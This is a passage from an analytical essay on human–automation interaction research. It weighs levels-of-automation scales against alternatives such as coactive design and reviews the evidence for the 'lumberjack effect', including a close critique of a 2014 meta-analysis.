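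The set-up also limits what the results can show about recovery. Thirty students completed four trials each, for a total of 120, or twelve at each level, and only six of those twelve included failures. A student whose automation fails three times in ten minutes has little chance to become complacent, whereas the out-of-the-loop problem is most worrying when a system has run well for months. Kaber and Endsley nevertheless expected the benefits to carry over to foundries, nuclear power plants and refineries. The experiment gave them reason to test that idea but couldn't confirm it.

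Kaber's doctoral dissertation, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, gives an early example of the conflicting results he later conceded. Thirty subjects did a similar control task while also watching a gauge. Kaber tested five of the levels and varied how much of the time the automation was on, from none to all. Batch processing gave the best overall performance, as it had for the number of boxes dealt with in the other experiment. But the level of automation had little effect on workload, which depended mainly on how long the automation was on.

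The effects of level and time did not add up, either. Batch processing did best overall, but not when the automation was on all the time, which was otherwise the best time setting. A designer therefore couldn't look up the two effects separately and combine them. Including the five time settings would turn Kaber's sixty entries into three hundred.

A scale can be a good way to organise experiments even if its ranking predicts very little. Because the experimenters had defined the levels beforehand, they could find that queueing hurts recovery and that shared planning can slow people down. Other researchers can also repeat the conditions and see where the results disagree.

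### Endsley's oversight model

Endsley deals with this by giving the level of automation a smaller role. In the title of her 2018 commentary, she calls it "a key aspect of autonomy design", and her broader Human-Autonomy System Oversight model covers what else a designer has to get right. She presents that model in *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* (Endsley, 2018), the slides from a talk she gave that April.

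The model addresses what Endsley calls the automation conundrum. As designers add automation and make it more reliable and robust, the people overseeing it become less likely to notice critical information and less able to take over when it fails.

Endsley thinks designers can partly counter this through the interface. It should show operators the information they need, make the automation's current mode and limits obvious, and help operators through a handover. Operators should also be able to understand what the system is doing and predict what it will do next. Trust also depends on the system's reliability, operators' confidence in their own ability and the pressure of other tasks, so the same display may work well for one crew and badly for another.

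The level of automation belongs to another group of choices, about how the person and the automation interact. A designer decides how much to automate each function, such as recognising objects or guiding a vehicle, and when the level should change. Endsley adds the range of functions the automation controls, the range of conditions it can handle and how detailed people's instructions to it are. An operator may steer by hand, program a sequence of actions, call up a prepared plan or state a goal. This scale of instruction detail covers much of what Miller meant by abstraction.

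The model addresses several of the critics' complaints. Designers can use it to record how interfaces differ between systems at the same level. The level can also vary by function and change during operation, which meets some of the complaints about using one rank for an entire vehicle.

But the more the other variables matter, the less anyone can conclude from the level alone. As Endsley presents it, designers can use the model to decide what to consider, but not to estimate how much a better display can make up for a higher level. A designer choosing between a level 4 system with a poor interface and a level 6 system with a good one would still have to build and test both. The scale remains useful for describing the options, but that is a much weaker claim than saying it predicts how people will perform.

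Her case also depends on the automation needing a person to supervise it. She compared Waymo's test cars, which drove 5,596 miles per disengagement in 2017, with human drivers, who drove 491,641 miles per crash in 2015. A disengagement means only that the automation stopped driving and a person took over, so comparing it with a crash exaggerates the difference in safety. Still, someone has to be ready to intervene until a system is safer on its own than people are. If a system is reliably safe alone, there is much less reason to choose a level of automation for the sake of the operator's awareness.

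### Wickens's degree of automation

Wickens keeps more of the original idea. His "degree of automation" combines levels and stages in one measure, so that researchers can state and test general claims about how much automation a system has.

Designs are easy to rank by degree of automation when each one does everything the previous one does and more. For example, one version of the undersea robot might only highlight possible handles, a second might also recommend a grip, and a third might also close the claw.

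Other designs are harder to rank. One system might track the instrument and calculate the load on every handle, but leave the operator to choose a grip and drive the arm. Another might show plain video but close the claw automatically once the operator has pointed to a handle. The first has much more automation in the early stages, while the second has some in the last stage. Giving later stages more weight favours the second, which makes some sense because an operator who chooses and acts has a reason to work out what is happening. But someone still has to judge how much early automation it takes to outweigh a little late automation.

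Ranking designs by degree of automation works best for comparing versions of one system that differ in a clear order. It also lets researchers combine experiments on very different machines, such as those used in surgery and aviation. Wickens's group did this in a pooled analysis of 18 studies, converting the degrees of automation in each study to ranks. But a rank of 3 in one study needn't mean the same amount of automation as a rank of 3 in another, and the ranks don't show how far apart two neighbouring designs are.

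A designer needs to know the size of an effect as well as its direction. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues give the example of a system that helps surgeons find their way during an operation. They would expect a more automated version to improve speed and accuracy and reduce workload while it works, but to do more harm when it fails. If, for example, it saved one minute in each normal operation but added sixty minutes when it failed, it would save time overall only if it failed in fewer than one operation in 61. If a failure added ten minutes, the limit would be one in 11. The hospital could predict the trade-off from a ranking, but it would need the actual times and failure rates to decide whether to buy the system.

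According to Kaber, a small step up the scale can suddenly change how people respond to automation. The 1999 queueing results look like an example. Designers would want to know in advance where these jumps will occur, but they can't work that out from an ordering of less to more automation. The simplifications and elaborations that Wickens proposed for his model respond to this problem.

Wickens and his colleagues concede that their pooled evidence lacked real operators in complex settings, and they leave open whether the lumberjack effect holds there. Degree of automation gives researchers a clear hypothesis to test, but it would satisfy Kaber's condition only if its predictions also held for the people and systems designers have in mind.

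### Sheridan and the limits of a science of design

Sheridan had been encouraging doubt about function allocation for a long time. In 1997 he organised and chaired a debate on the proposition that people can never allocate functions between humans and machines rationally. *Can The Allocation of Function Between Humans and Machines Ever be Done* (Sheridan, Hancock and colleagues, 1998) summarised it. Richard Pew and Harold Van Cott argued for the proposition, and Peter Hancock and David Woods argued against it. Five years after the debate, Woods joined Dekker in attacking allocation by substitution. The two positions are compatible, since a rational method could be possible even if the usual ones are bad. Woods may also have simply been arguing the side he had agreed to take.

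In his 2018 reply, Sheridan doubted that function allocation could become a science and said that he had never meant levels as "a prescription for designing automation". *Unsafe At Any Level* (Canellas and Haga, 2020), which criticises the use of levels for cars, quotes that phrase and reports that he considered the US road safety regulator's driving categories a key example of levels that do not suit their context. He objected to their use in classification and communication as well as in design. Sheridan introduced levels, but he did not think every scale could serve as a common vocabulary.

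The scales are easiest to defend as a source of design ideas, because that use depends little on whether their predictions hold. An engineer can use the 1978 table to think of arrangements worth trying, such as letting the operator veto a grip instead of approving it, and then test a prototype to see which works better. Jamieson and Skraaning recommend something similar, borrowing Sheridan's example of a bridge builder who has to start from subjective intuitions before moving on to objective tools.

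Sheridan's view gives Kaber very little support, however. If function allocation will remain mostly a craft, researchers are unlikely to produce the detailed entries that Kaber's descriptive levels need. Sheridan's view is also hard to reconcile with the paper he wrote with Parasuraman and Wickens in 2000, which offered stages and levels as an objective basis for deciding what to automate. A designer who followed that paper would expect research on human performance to narrow the choice, but on Sheridan's later view the designer should expect to do much of the narrowing by trial and error.

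The recent *Designing by Degree* makes a more modest case, presenting levels of automation, together with patterns for designing teams, as a "shared language" for systems in which people and machines must adapt to changing conditions. A shared language can help engineers, operators and managers notice that they mean different things by "automatic". It has to be accurate enough to do this, though, because a label that covers very different interfaces can hide a disagreement.

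### Dropping a theory without a replacement

Kaber's argument that no replacement for the scales is ready seems reasonable to anyone who has to finish a design. Jamieson and Skraaning call it false, arguing that if the evidence goes against a theory, nobody should dismiss its critics for lacking a better one.

This is correct as a point about what to believe. If experiments showed that a higher level sometimes improves situation awareness and sometimes reduces it, the lack of a rival theory would not make either prediction more reliable. A designer would do better to admit that the answer is unknown and test the system than to rely on a table that is often wrong. Kaber's remark that the field is in its infancy does little to justify relying on the scales, because a young theory may be worth researching further but not yet reliable enough to guide design.

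Kaber's argument is stronger as design advice. A designer who discards the scale still has to divide the work, and the usual default, as Kaber and Endsley had warned, leaves the operator with whatever the computer can't do. With a list of intermediate arrangements, the designer might at least consider keeping the operator involved. This benefit doesn't depend on accurate predictions, but the designer does have to treat the list as a set of possibilities. Someone who chose level 5 because "intermediate levels keep people aware" would be relying on a generalisation that the 1999 experiment did not support.

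Timing also supports Kaber's case for the scales. He wants designers to consider how people will work with the automation from the earliest phase, so that they don't have to rebuild the system later or train operators to cope with a bad design. Jamieson and Skraaning prefer to learn from prototypes and realistic experiments, but somebody must decide what the first prototype will do, and using a rough scale to do so takes almost no effort. The danger is that the choice becomes fixed before anyone tests it, particularly if a contract or regulation already specifies the level.

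The disagreement is partly about what designers would do without levels. Even a crude scale might help designers who would otherwise automate everything they could, but it might only distract those who would otherwise study the work and test several arrangements. Jamieson and Skraaning point to airlines and drilling engineers who found levels of little use and carried on without them. Those cases show that practitioners can manage without the scales, but not that doing so improved their designs.

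Jamieson and Skraaning also think that the "no replacement" argument impedes the search for alternatives. It may, if journals and funders keep returning to the same variable, but the search had not stopped by 2018, when the issue that carried Kaber's article also carried several proposals for starting from something else. Whether the scales had a ready replacement depends on how well those proposals work.

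## Whether designers have anything better

Coactive design has the most detailed instructions of the rivals to levels. It is a method for planning how people and robots will rely on one another during a job, developed by a group at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) with colleagues elsewhere. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011), Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues objected that function allocation, supervisory control and several newer approaches all used levels to judge machines and divide up tasks. They published their own procedure three years later.

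### Coactive design step by step

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, start from capacity, meaning the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources that a person or machine needs to do an activity competently alone. A robot sent to fetch a soda needs to recognise the can, open the refrigerator and have enough battery charge. If it lacks something essential, it has a "hard" dependency, which somebody must meet. "Soft" dependencies are optional opportunities to do the job better by working together, as when a colleague mentions that it has started to rain. Johnson and colleagues suspect that great teams differ from good ones mainly in how they handle soft dependencies.

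Meeting one dependency often creates another. A blind person who relies on a guide dog to get around also needs a way to tell the dog where to go. The procedure therefore loops back on itself:

1. Break the job into tasks and subtasks, and list the capacities each one requires, such as sensing, interpreting, deciding and acting.
2. List the possible team arrangements, each with one performer and one or more supporters.
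3. Rate each party's ability to perform or support, using four colours.
4. Look for pathways. Choosing a performer and any supporters for every capacity gives one way through the whole job.
5. For each relationship worth supporting, work out who must observe what, who must be able to predict what, and who must be able to direct whom.
6. Build something that meets those requirements, then check how it has changed the other relationships.

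Steps 1 to 4 make up the interdependence analysis, which designers record in a table. The colours mean different things for performers and supporters.

| Colour | Performer | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it | Could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not reliably | Could make the work more reliable |
| Orange | Has some of the capacity, but not enough | Must supply what is missing |
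| Red | Can't do it | Can't help |

A yellow performer with a red supporter is a weak point with no backup, but if the supporter is also yellow, the designer can build a way for it to help.

Johnson and colleagues illustrate step 5 with a robot from a 2001 thesis by Terrence Fong. The robot could steer around obstacles but could not reliably tell whether it could drive through one. A person could help, but only if the person could see the obstacle (observability), the robot asked for help before going on (predictability), and the answer changed what the robot did (directability). Fong met all three requirements with a handheld computer that displayed a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question.

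Johnson and colleagues' method lets designers check an idea, such as the handheld computer, against a list of requirements, but designers still have to come up with the idea. Johnson and colleagues expect coming up with ideas to remain "more of an art than a science", which is close to what Sheridan said about design in general.

### Planning a robot's footsteps

IHMC used coactive design in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, the Pentagon research agency's competition for disaster-response robots. IHMC's humanoid robot, Atlas, had to cross mud, hills and debris under the control of a distant operator. A person or software had to plan where Atlas put its feet.

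A designer working with the 1978 scale could treat the footstep plan as a decision and go through the levels. At level 1 the operator places every step. At level 5 the computer plans a path and the robot walks it once the operator approves, and at level 6 the robot sets off unless the operator objects. At level 7 the robot walks and reports afterwards. The designer might choose level 5, or use level 7 on flat ground and level 1 on rubble. These are real options, and the scale is a quick way to find them. But the designer still doesn't know what the operator must see to judge a path, or whether the operator can move one bad step without rejecting the rest of the path.

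An interdependence analysis starts by splitting up the task. The ratings below are illustrative and follow the team's descriptions of its robot and interface.

| Capacity needed | Robot | Operator | Pathways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a destination | Can't | Can | Operator only |
| Judge whether the ground is safe | Unreliable | Unreliable from a distance, but can improve on the robot's judgement | Either, or both together |
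| Place the footsteps | Can, but sometimes misplaces one | Can place or correct them | Either, or both together |
| Keep balance during a step | Can | Can't help | Robot only |

If a designer wants the robot to propose footsteps and the operator to check them, the operator must be able to see the steps and the terrain in one picture before the robot moves, and to change a single step. The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition's *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC) Using Human-Machine Teamwork to Perform Disaster Response* (2017) describes an interface along these lines. It showed planned footsteps on a map made from laser scans, in colours that indicated danger, and the operator could drag a ring at the end of the path to change the target or the direction the robot faced. Software the team wrote after the competition lets an operator who spots a misplaced step pause the walk, correct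 the step and continue.

The balance row matters because signals in the first round of the competition took at least half a second, so an operator could do almost nothing to stop a fall. Johnson and colleagues concluded that the walking software had no backup, so they put a great deal of work into making it reliable.

A careful user of levels could rate the four capacities separately and reach much the same division of labour, with the operator choosing the destination and the robot keeping its balance. Interdependence analysis improves on this in the two middle rows. Under Endsley and Kaber's 1999 taxonomy, the entry there would only be "both", whereas Johnson and colleagues also ask what each party needs from the other. Their table is still partly a function allocation, since it names a performer for every capacity, so coactive design extends the question of who does what more than it replaces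 it.

### The evidence from the robot competition

The competition's first round, in 2013, took place entirely in simulation. Twenty-six teams attempted five versions each of a walking task, a driving task and a task that required connecting a hose and opening a valve. IHMC won with 52 points out of 60, and Worcester Polytechnic Institute came second with 39.

The team's work on the hose task is more informative than its score. Johnson and colleagues first tried to automate grasping and lifting the hose by replaying a recorded sequence of actions. This failed repeatedly because the robot couldn't tell whether it had a proper grip and the operator had no chance to check. They then played the sequence one step at a time and displayed each action in advance. This was still inadequate because an operator who saw that a step would go wrong could only abort and write a new script. In the version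 that worked, the operator could also edit, repeat or skip steps.

On the 1978 scale, the change from automatic replay to step-by-step replay is roughly a move from level 7 to level 5. The last change barely affects the level, because the computer still proposes each action and the person still lets it proceed, but that change made the scripts usable. In the five competition runs of the hose task, the operator used 50 scripts and let half of them run without intervening. Eight scripts failed, and the team recovered every time.

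Another result from the hose task counts against choosing one arrangement and discarding the rest. The operator gave 99% of arm commands by dragging a virtual arm on the screen, which was much easier than setting each joint. The other 1% controlled the joints directly, and three of the five runs would have failed without them. A designer looking for the single best level could easily have removed direct joint control.

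None of this shows that coactive design works better than levels of automation. Nobody gave the same robot to comparable teams using different methods, and the team from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition included the people who invented coactive design. The inventors acknowledge that a creative designer could have come up with the same features without it. The institute also says a major reason for the team's success was software that kept working when one part failed, and it describes a strict training schedule for operators.

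IHMC came second in both later rounds, which used a physical robot. At the 2015 Finals it completed all eight tasks in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, with two falls. Tighter limits on communication and time had led the team to add more automation, including computer vision to help the operator find objects. According to The Robot Report, the South Korean team KAIST won, and Carnegie Mellon, which came third, used a method similar to IHMC's.

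A broader study by Norton, Ober and colleagues, *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (2017), gives the approach some support. It compared how 20 of the 23 teams controlled their robots with how well they did. Teams performed better when they balanced the operator's capabilities with the robot's and combined sensor data in displays with different viewpoints. IHMC's operator used such a display, which could be turned to any angle, for 87% of on-screen commands in the hose task. The study found only correlations, though, and stronger teams may have built better interfaces as well as better robots.

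A supporter of function allocation could also endorse "balancing capabilities". Carnegie Mellon's team leader, Tony Stentz, told reporters that the robot did what it was good at and the human did what humans are good at, a division of labor Fitts could have proposed in 1951. The Robot Report described IHMC's method as "a sliding scale of autonomy". Outsiders evidently find it easy to miss the practical difference between coactive design and a flexible use of levels.

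### Four other proposals

Neelam Naikar's alternative concerns whole organisations more than single robots. In *Integrated System Design*, Naikar and Elix (2016) draw on field studies of people who reorganise their work when conditions change, in ways that a chart of their normal roles would not show. On aircraft carriers, the formal hierarchy loosens during complex operations, and junior sailors can make critical decisions. In operating theatres, an anaesthetist may help the scrub nurse when the circulating nurse is busy.

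Naikar and Elix propose a diagram of work organisation possibilities, which shows how people and machines could share the work without tying those arrangements to a particular situation. Designers then use the diagram to plan interfaces, teams, training and automation together. For example, if an anaesthetist might have to help a nurse, the training and the layout of the room should allow for it.

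In 2016 they said that researchers still had to validate the idea and establish whether industry could use it. Elix and Naikar (2020) then used the diagram to develop designs in a case study, *Designing for Adaptation in Workers’ Individual Behaviors and Collective Structures*. This is evidence that its inventors can design with it. It is harder to show whether other designers can, and whether the resulting systems cope better with surprises.

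Catherine Burns combines Wickens's degree of automation with cognitive work analysis, as Kaber (2019) explains in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*. Cognitive work analysis is a family of methods that begin with the purposes and constraints of the work instead of a list of tasks. On the undersea job, an analyst would establish what the recovery is for, what could damage the instrument and which decisions the crew cannot avoid before considering how much to automate. Burns's method still uses degree of automation, so anyone who thinks that measure is faulty can't use her method as a replacement.

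Cognitive work analysis has been used in industry, including in a major safety-related digital upgrade at a US nuclear plant, as Kovesdi (2023) reports in *A Review of Sociotechnical Approaches for Nuclear Power Plant Modernization*. Analysts used decision ladders, which are diagrams of the information and steps that lead to a decision, to describe how licensed operators would deal with particular disturbances. From these they derived criteria for judging whether operators could still perform important manual actions after the upgrade. This example shows that the work analysis can be useful, but it doesn't support Burns's addition of degree of automation. Kovesdi also presents these methods as ways to improve function allocation, so at least some practitioners see no need to choose between the two.

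In *Informing Autonomous System Design*, Cummings (2018) starts from the kind of thinking a task demands, building on the distinction between skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based behaviour that Jens Rasmussen made famous in 1983. Holding a robot arm steady in a current is skill-based, following the procedure for a slipping claw is rule-based, and freeing an instrument from an unforeseen tangle is knowledge-based. Cummings relates these kinds of reasoning to expertise and uncertainty, so that a designer can ask whether the machine has the expertise the situation requires.

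This gives designers a reason for an allocation, which a level number alone does not. But Cummings describes the framework as a way to help people from different technical backgrounds think about function allocation. Evidence that it helps people understand a problem better would not show that it helps them build better systems.

Ben Shneiderman plots human control and computer automation on separate axes, which gives four regions. His surgical robots and airbags fall into two of them. Piano playing, which is high only on human control, and a mousetrap, which is low on both, fall into the other two. He also marks the extremes of both axes as dangerous. He puts the automatic system behind the Boeing 737 MAX crashes at the extreme of automation, because Boeing left it out of the manual and did not train pilots to override it. Too much human control can also be dangerous, which is why aircraft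 have interlocks that prevent pilots from engaging reverse thrust in flight.

The examples make the idea easy to grasp, but they were chosen to fit it. Shneiderman gives no procedure for measuring control, so two designers could put the same product in different places. He also rejects the language of his fellow critics, naming Johnson and colleagues, and denies that computers are teammates or "co-active partners". The disagreement is mostly about responsibility. IHMC's operator could see, stop and correct the robot, which is the sort of control Shneiderman wants. But he worries that designers who think of a machine as a partner will be less clear about who is in charge.

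### When seeing more doesn't help

Most of these methods, and Endsley's oversight model, depend on operators being able to see what the automation is doing, which human factors researchers call transparency. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments that tested transparency with licensed nuclear crews. The crews worked in a full-scope simulator, a replica control room that reproduces the behaviour of a whole plant.

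In two of the experiments, the researchers displayed the workings of component-level automation, which included controllers, interlocks that block unsafe actions, and protections that act automatically on a single part of the plant. The crews performed better, much as the principle predicts. The benefits did not reappear in the remaining experiment, where the automation carried out operating procedures itself and separate displays presented it as an agent.

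The kind of automation and the way the displays represented it had both changed, so the experiments can't show which was responsible. A failure to find benefits also doesn't mean that transparency did harm. But the result is awkward for anyone who hopes to make highly automated systems safe by adding better displays. An operator who sees that a valve controller has reached its limit has something specific to act on. It is much less obvious what an operator needs to see, or when, while a program works through a long procedure.

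Military research on transparency has produced similarly mixed results. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) reviewed tests of a leading model for displaying what a computer agent is doing and why. Task performance only sometimes improved as predicted. Effects on situation awareness were small or absent, and the evidence on workload was weak or patchy. Designs at supposedly equal levels of transparency also displayed different information, which makes the results hard to compare. Levels of automation have the same problem, and replacing one ordered scale with another seems unlikely to solve it.

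These findings count less against coactive design than against a general rule that more transparency is better. Johnson and colleagues tell designers to provide enough observability for the relationships they have chosen, and warn that too much information can be as bad as too little. But they have no formula for how much is enough, so designers of an automated procedure in a nuclear plant would have to find out by testing, just as they would after choosing a level of automation.

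### Kaber's division of labour

Kaber had earlier presented levels of automation as the only serious option. By 2019, Kaber recommended using them alongside most of the rival methods, each at a suitable point in a system's life.

| Phase | Recommended methods |
|---|---|
| Concept | Original levels; Burns's combination; Cummings's framework; Endsley's oversight model; Wickens's degree of automation |
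| Detailed design | Kaber's descriptive levels; Cummings's framework again; coactive design; Lee's network analysis; degree of automation again |
| Development and testing | Coactive design with interdependence analysis; network analysis; Miller's ideas on negotiating tasks; Naikar's diagrams |
| Operation | Miller's ideas again; Kirlik's study of how operators adapt; performance data to correct the descriptive levels |
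| Retirement or redesign | Operating data to refine coactive design; network analysis |

In 2018 Kaber defended levels of automation partly because nothing was ready to replace them. A year later he recommended coactive design for detailed design and testing, when engineers settle much of what operators will see and do. This was a large concession, because his earlier argument no longer works for at least those phases.

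He waits until then because coactive design requires data on what people and machines can do and on the planned flow of work. That is a fair point about a brand-new system, but a designer who chooses a level at the concept stage is also guessing what the machine will be able to do, and could just as well put those guesses into a rough interdependence table. Johnson and colleagues expect the table to change as the design develops.

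Waiting can also waste development time. IHMC had nine months to prepare for the first round, and it saved time by not building software to recognise the hose, because the operator could do that easily and more reliably. A team that had first committed to highly automated grasping might have spent months on a problem it didn't need to solve. The critics mainly worry that levels steer designers at the start of a project, and Kaber's schedule puts the original levels first.

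The timing of Naikar's diagrams is harder to defend. Kaber places them in development and testing because he thinks they need a prototype and observations of how people adapt to it. Naikar and Elix want designers to use them to coordinate the design of interfaces, teams, training and automation, but designers have already made many of those choices by the time there is a prototype to test.

The schedule is also untested. Kaber presented the best timing for each method as an open question and said some were still under development. He suggested that one method's output could feed into another, which is plausible in some cases. For instance, the 1999 taxonomy could supply a first draft of who performs each function in an interdependence table. But a project that followed all his recommendations would use five methods before it finished the concept phase, and a small team might reasonably ask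 which ones it could skip.

Designers can use levels and competing approaches on the same project, as Kaber's schedule proposes, since nothing in coactive design prevents them from sketching a few levels first. But the schedule doesn't answer Jamieson and Skraaning's objection to the predictions made from levels. In the concept phase, Kaber wants designers to use the original levels to identify feasible ways of dividing the work and then to project how the system will perform. Identifying those divisions requires no theory of human performance, but the projections are only as good as the evidence that levels predict what people will do.

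## Whether levels predict human performance

The most specific prediction made from levels is the lumberjack effect, in which more automation improves routine performance but worsens the handling of failures. More automation should also reduce operators' workload in normal operation, and their trouble with failures should come mainly from losing track of the situation. If this is true, a designer can know before building anything which way each increase in automation will change performance.

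The designer also needs to know how quickly operators get worse at handling failures as automation increases. If they cope equally well at low and medium degrees of automation and do badly only at the highest, medium automation would improve routine work without making them worse at handling failures. But if they get worse from the first step, every gain in routine work comes with poorer handling of failures.

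Some experiments found the trade-off and others didn't, while Endsley and Kiris's 1995 study favoured the middle levels. Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey therefore combined 18 experiments in a meta-analysis, published in the journal *Human Factors* in 2014. Both sides have argued about the meta-analysis since.

### How the 2014 meta-analysis scored each study

Onnasch and colleagues searched databases, journals and conference proceedings from 1990 onwards and asked other researchers for unpublished reports. A study qualified if it compared at least two degrees of automation on at least one relevant measure. In 2020 Wickens and colleagues described a stricter rule, under which each study also had to measure either situation awareness or performance after an unexpected failure. But the 2014 analysis includes studies that contributed only a score for routine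 work. The lumberjack effect is a claim about both routine work and work after a failure, but only nine of the 18 studies measured how well people did the job by hand after the automation failed.

None of the 18 studies compared heavy automation at an early stage with light automation at a late stage, so the results don't help with the designs that are hardest to rank.

The experiments measured performance in different units, such as the time people took to find a fault or the accuracy of their decisions, and few reported effect sizes that others could combine. The team therefore ranked the conditions in each study twice, from least to most automated and from worst to best result. Two conditions tied on results unless the difference between them was statistically significant, which usually means that a difference at least that large would turn up less than one time in twenty if there were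 no real difference.

They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, a measure of correlation that runs from −1 for opposite orders to +1 for identical ones. Tau compares the conditions two at a time. Suppose an experiment tests low, medium and high automation in a fault-finding task. People find faults significantly faster with high automation than with low or medium, but their speeds with low and medium don't differ significantly.

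| Pair of conditions | More automated | Better result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low and medium | Medium | Tie | 0 |
| Low and high | High | High | +1 |
| Medium and high | High | High | +1 |

The scores add up to 2. Tau is this sum divided by the square root of 3 × 2, because three pairs differ in automation and two differ in result. That gives 2/√6, or about 0.816, a value that appears four times in the meta-analysis, twice with a minus sign.

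Tau reflects the order of the conditions but not how far apart they are. In this experiment, it would be 0.816 whether the average times were 30, 29 and 28 seconds or 30, 29 and 5 seconds, as long as the same differences were significant. A designer therefore can't use tau to judge whether a more automated system is worth its extra risk.

A tau of zero is also ambiguous. A study that finds no significant differences gets a tau of zero because all its conditions tie, even if it had too few participants to detect a large effect.

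### What the 18 studies showed

The team averaged the taus for each measure and tested whether the average differed from zero in the predicted direction. A study with three people in each condition counted as much as one with thirty.

| Measure | Studies | Average tau | Results of individual studies as automation increased | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | 12 better, 3 no relation, 1 worse | Below 0.001 |
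| Performance by hand after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 | 5 worse, 4 not | 0.03 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 6 lower, 4 no relation, 2 higher | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 5 worse, 4 no relation, 2 better | 0.049 |

The p-value is the chance of getting an average at least this far from zero, in the predicted direction, if automation had no effect. The benefit for routine work is well supported, but it is the least surprising result, since few organisations would install automation that made normal work worse. The evidence on breakdowns is weaker. The result for situation awareness only just passes the usual 0.05 threshold, and the result for workload just misses it.

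The way situation awareness was measured raises a further problem. Some studies asked people directly what they knew. For others, the team inferred lost awareness from mistakes, such as missing a critical event that the automation had failed to flag or following its bad advice. If mistakes during failures count as lost awareness, the link between lost awareness and poor responses to failure is partly a matter of definition.

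Onnasch and colleagues considered the lumberjack effect fairly conclusively confirmed. They also thought the danger begins when automation goes from helping people understand a situation to helping them choose what to do about it. In the six studies that compared these two kinds of automation, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Their explanation was that people who choose actions themselves stay more aware of what is going on, much as people remember words better when they have had to come up with them. They advised designers who worry about failures to keep operators at least partly involved in choosing and carrying out actions.

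This advice is the most useful in the paper, but its support is among the weakest. The −0.90 figure comes from only two experiments, because the other four studies had no score for performance after a breakdown. The advice may well be correct, but a designer should treat it as a promising hypothesis.

The team also rejected the rule that medium automation is best, because they found no level below which people could be given more automation without performing worse when it failed. But Kendall's tau isn't suited to testing that rule. Suppose people do much better at the medium level than at the low and high ones, where they do equally badly. Going from low to medium counts as +1 and going from medium to high counts as −1, so tau is zero, just as it would be if the level of automation had no effect.

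### The four studies without students

In 2018 Jamieson and Skraaning objected that most of the 18 experiments had used students, often with only a few hours of training. Only four studies had used anyone else. Gloria Calhoun and colleagues (2009) tested military personnel on planning routes for unmanned aircraft. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell (2007) had military personnel schedule the work of several unmanned aircraft at once, in a futuristic scenario. Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman (2005) tested air traffic controllers, and Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder (2001) tested airline pilots. The main taus that Jamieson and Skraaning reproduced for these four studies are below, with a dash where a study had no score.

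| Study | Routine performance | After a breakdown | Workload | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calhoun and colleagues | −0.816 | – | – | 0 |
| Cummings and Mitchell | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| Metzger and Parasuraman | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sarter and Schroeder | +1 | – | – | – |

They saw little sign here that the degree of automation predicts anything in complex work. They accepted that the meta-analysis might help people who design for simple work environments, and remarked that leaving out these four studies would presumably make its predictions for student experiments more accurate. The figures for routine performance support this, since the four studies' taus average about 0.05 and those of the other twelve average about 0.66.

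However, only one study in the table, the study of controllers, measured performance after a failure. Jamieson and Skraaning therefore had only one result with which to dispute the lumberjack effect's prediction about failures, the part that worries designers most. Onnasch and colleagues had no stronger evidence for their claim that the trade-off was the same for experts as for students.

The pilots' row also has no score for performance when the automation failed, even though the 2014 paper cites Sarter and Schroeder's experiment as an example of the full trade-off, with better performance in routine conditions and worse performance under failure. The score is probably missing because the meta-analysis counted only complete breakdowns, after which people had to do the task by hand, which excludes a system that keeps running but gives bad advice. The study may be the best evidence of the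 lumberjack effect in professionals, but the table shows only its +1 for routine work.

In 2024 Endsley went back to the other three studies and argued that they mostly lean towards the lumberjack effect:

- Calhoun and colleagues had six participants. When the automation was unreliable, people were slower at higher levels, with a p-value of 0.16. The researchers themselves blamed the small sample for the lack of a significant result.
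- Cummings and Mitchell had three participants in each condition. People did worse when the computer acted unless they objected, which is roughly level 6 on the 1978 scale. The p-value was 0.07, and the problem was greatest when they had to replan often.
- Metzger and Parasuraman had 20 experienced controllers, who used an aid that detects conflicts between aircraft. They did better with the aid in normal conditions (p = 0.01). When it was unreliable, they tended to do worse with it than by hand (p = 0.14), even though that condition always came last and they had presumably had some practice by then.

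Endsley is right that a zero in the table is weak evidence of no effect. An experiment with three people in each condition could miss a very large effect. Her account of the controller study also suggests that the scoring hid some results. The table lists a zero for the controllers' routine performance, although she reports a significant benefit. The meta-analysis may have obscured that benefit by merging several measures into one ranking. The table also lists a zero for situation awareness, which she says the study didn't measure.

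But her trends don't confirm the lumberjack effect. If automation had no effect, three independent results would still all lean in the predicted direction one time in eight, and each study offered several results to choose from. Designers also can't learn much about experts from the military participants, because Calhoun's had no expertise in the task, as Jamieson and Skraaning noted, and Endsley describes both military groups as inexperienced. And in routine work, Calhoun's participants did significantly worse with more automation, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts they would do better.

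Both sides of the debate have very little data on professionals. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested how the degree of automation affects nuclear operators' performance in a full-scope simulator.

### A tendency or a rule

Endsley also argues that a few contrary studies don't refute the lumberjack effect, because it is a claim about probability and need not hold every time. In her view, automation works well most of the time and people often catch its mistakes, but more automation makes them more likely to miss those mistakes.

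This is a reasonable way to understand the effect, but the effect is hard to test. Suppose that operators miss 10% of failures at a low degree of automation and 20% at a high one, which would be a serious difference in a cockpit. If each person faced a single failure, an experiment would need about 200 people at each degree to have an 80% chance of a significant result. Researchers can recruit 400 students, but very few could recruit that many air traffic controllers or reactor operators. This difficulty seems to support Price's prediction that designers would never have the data they needed.

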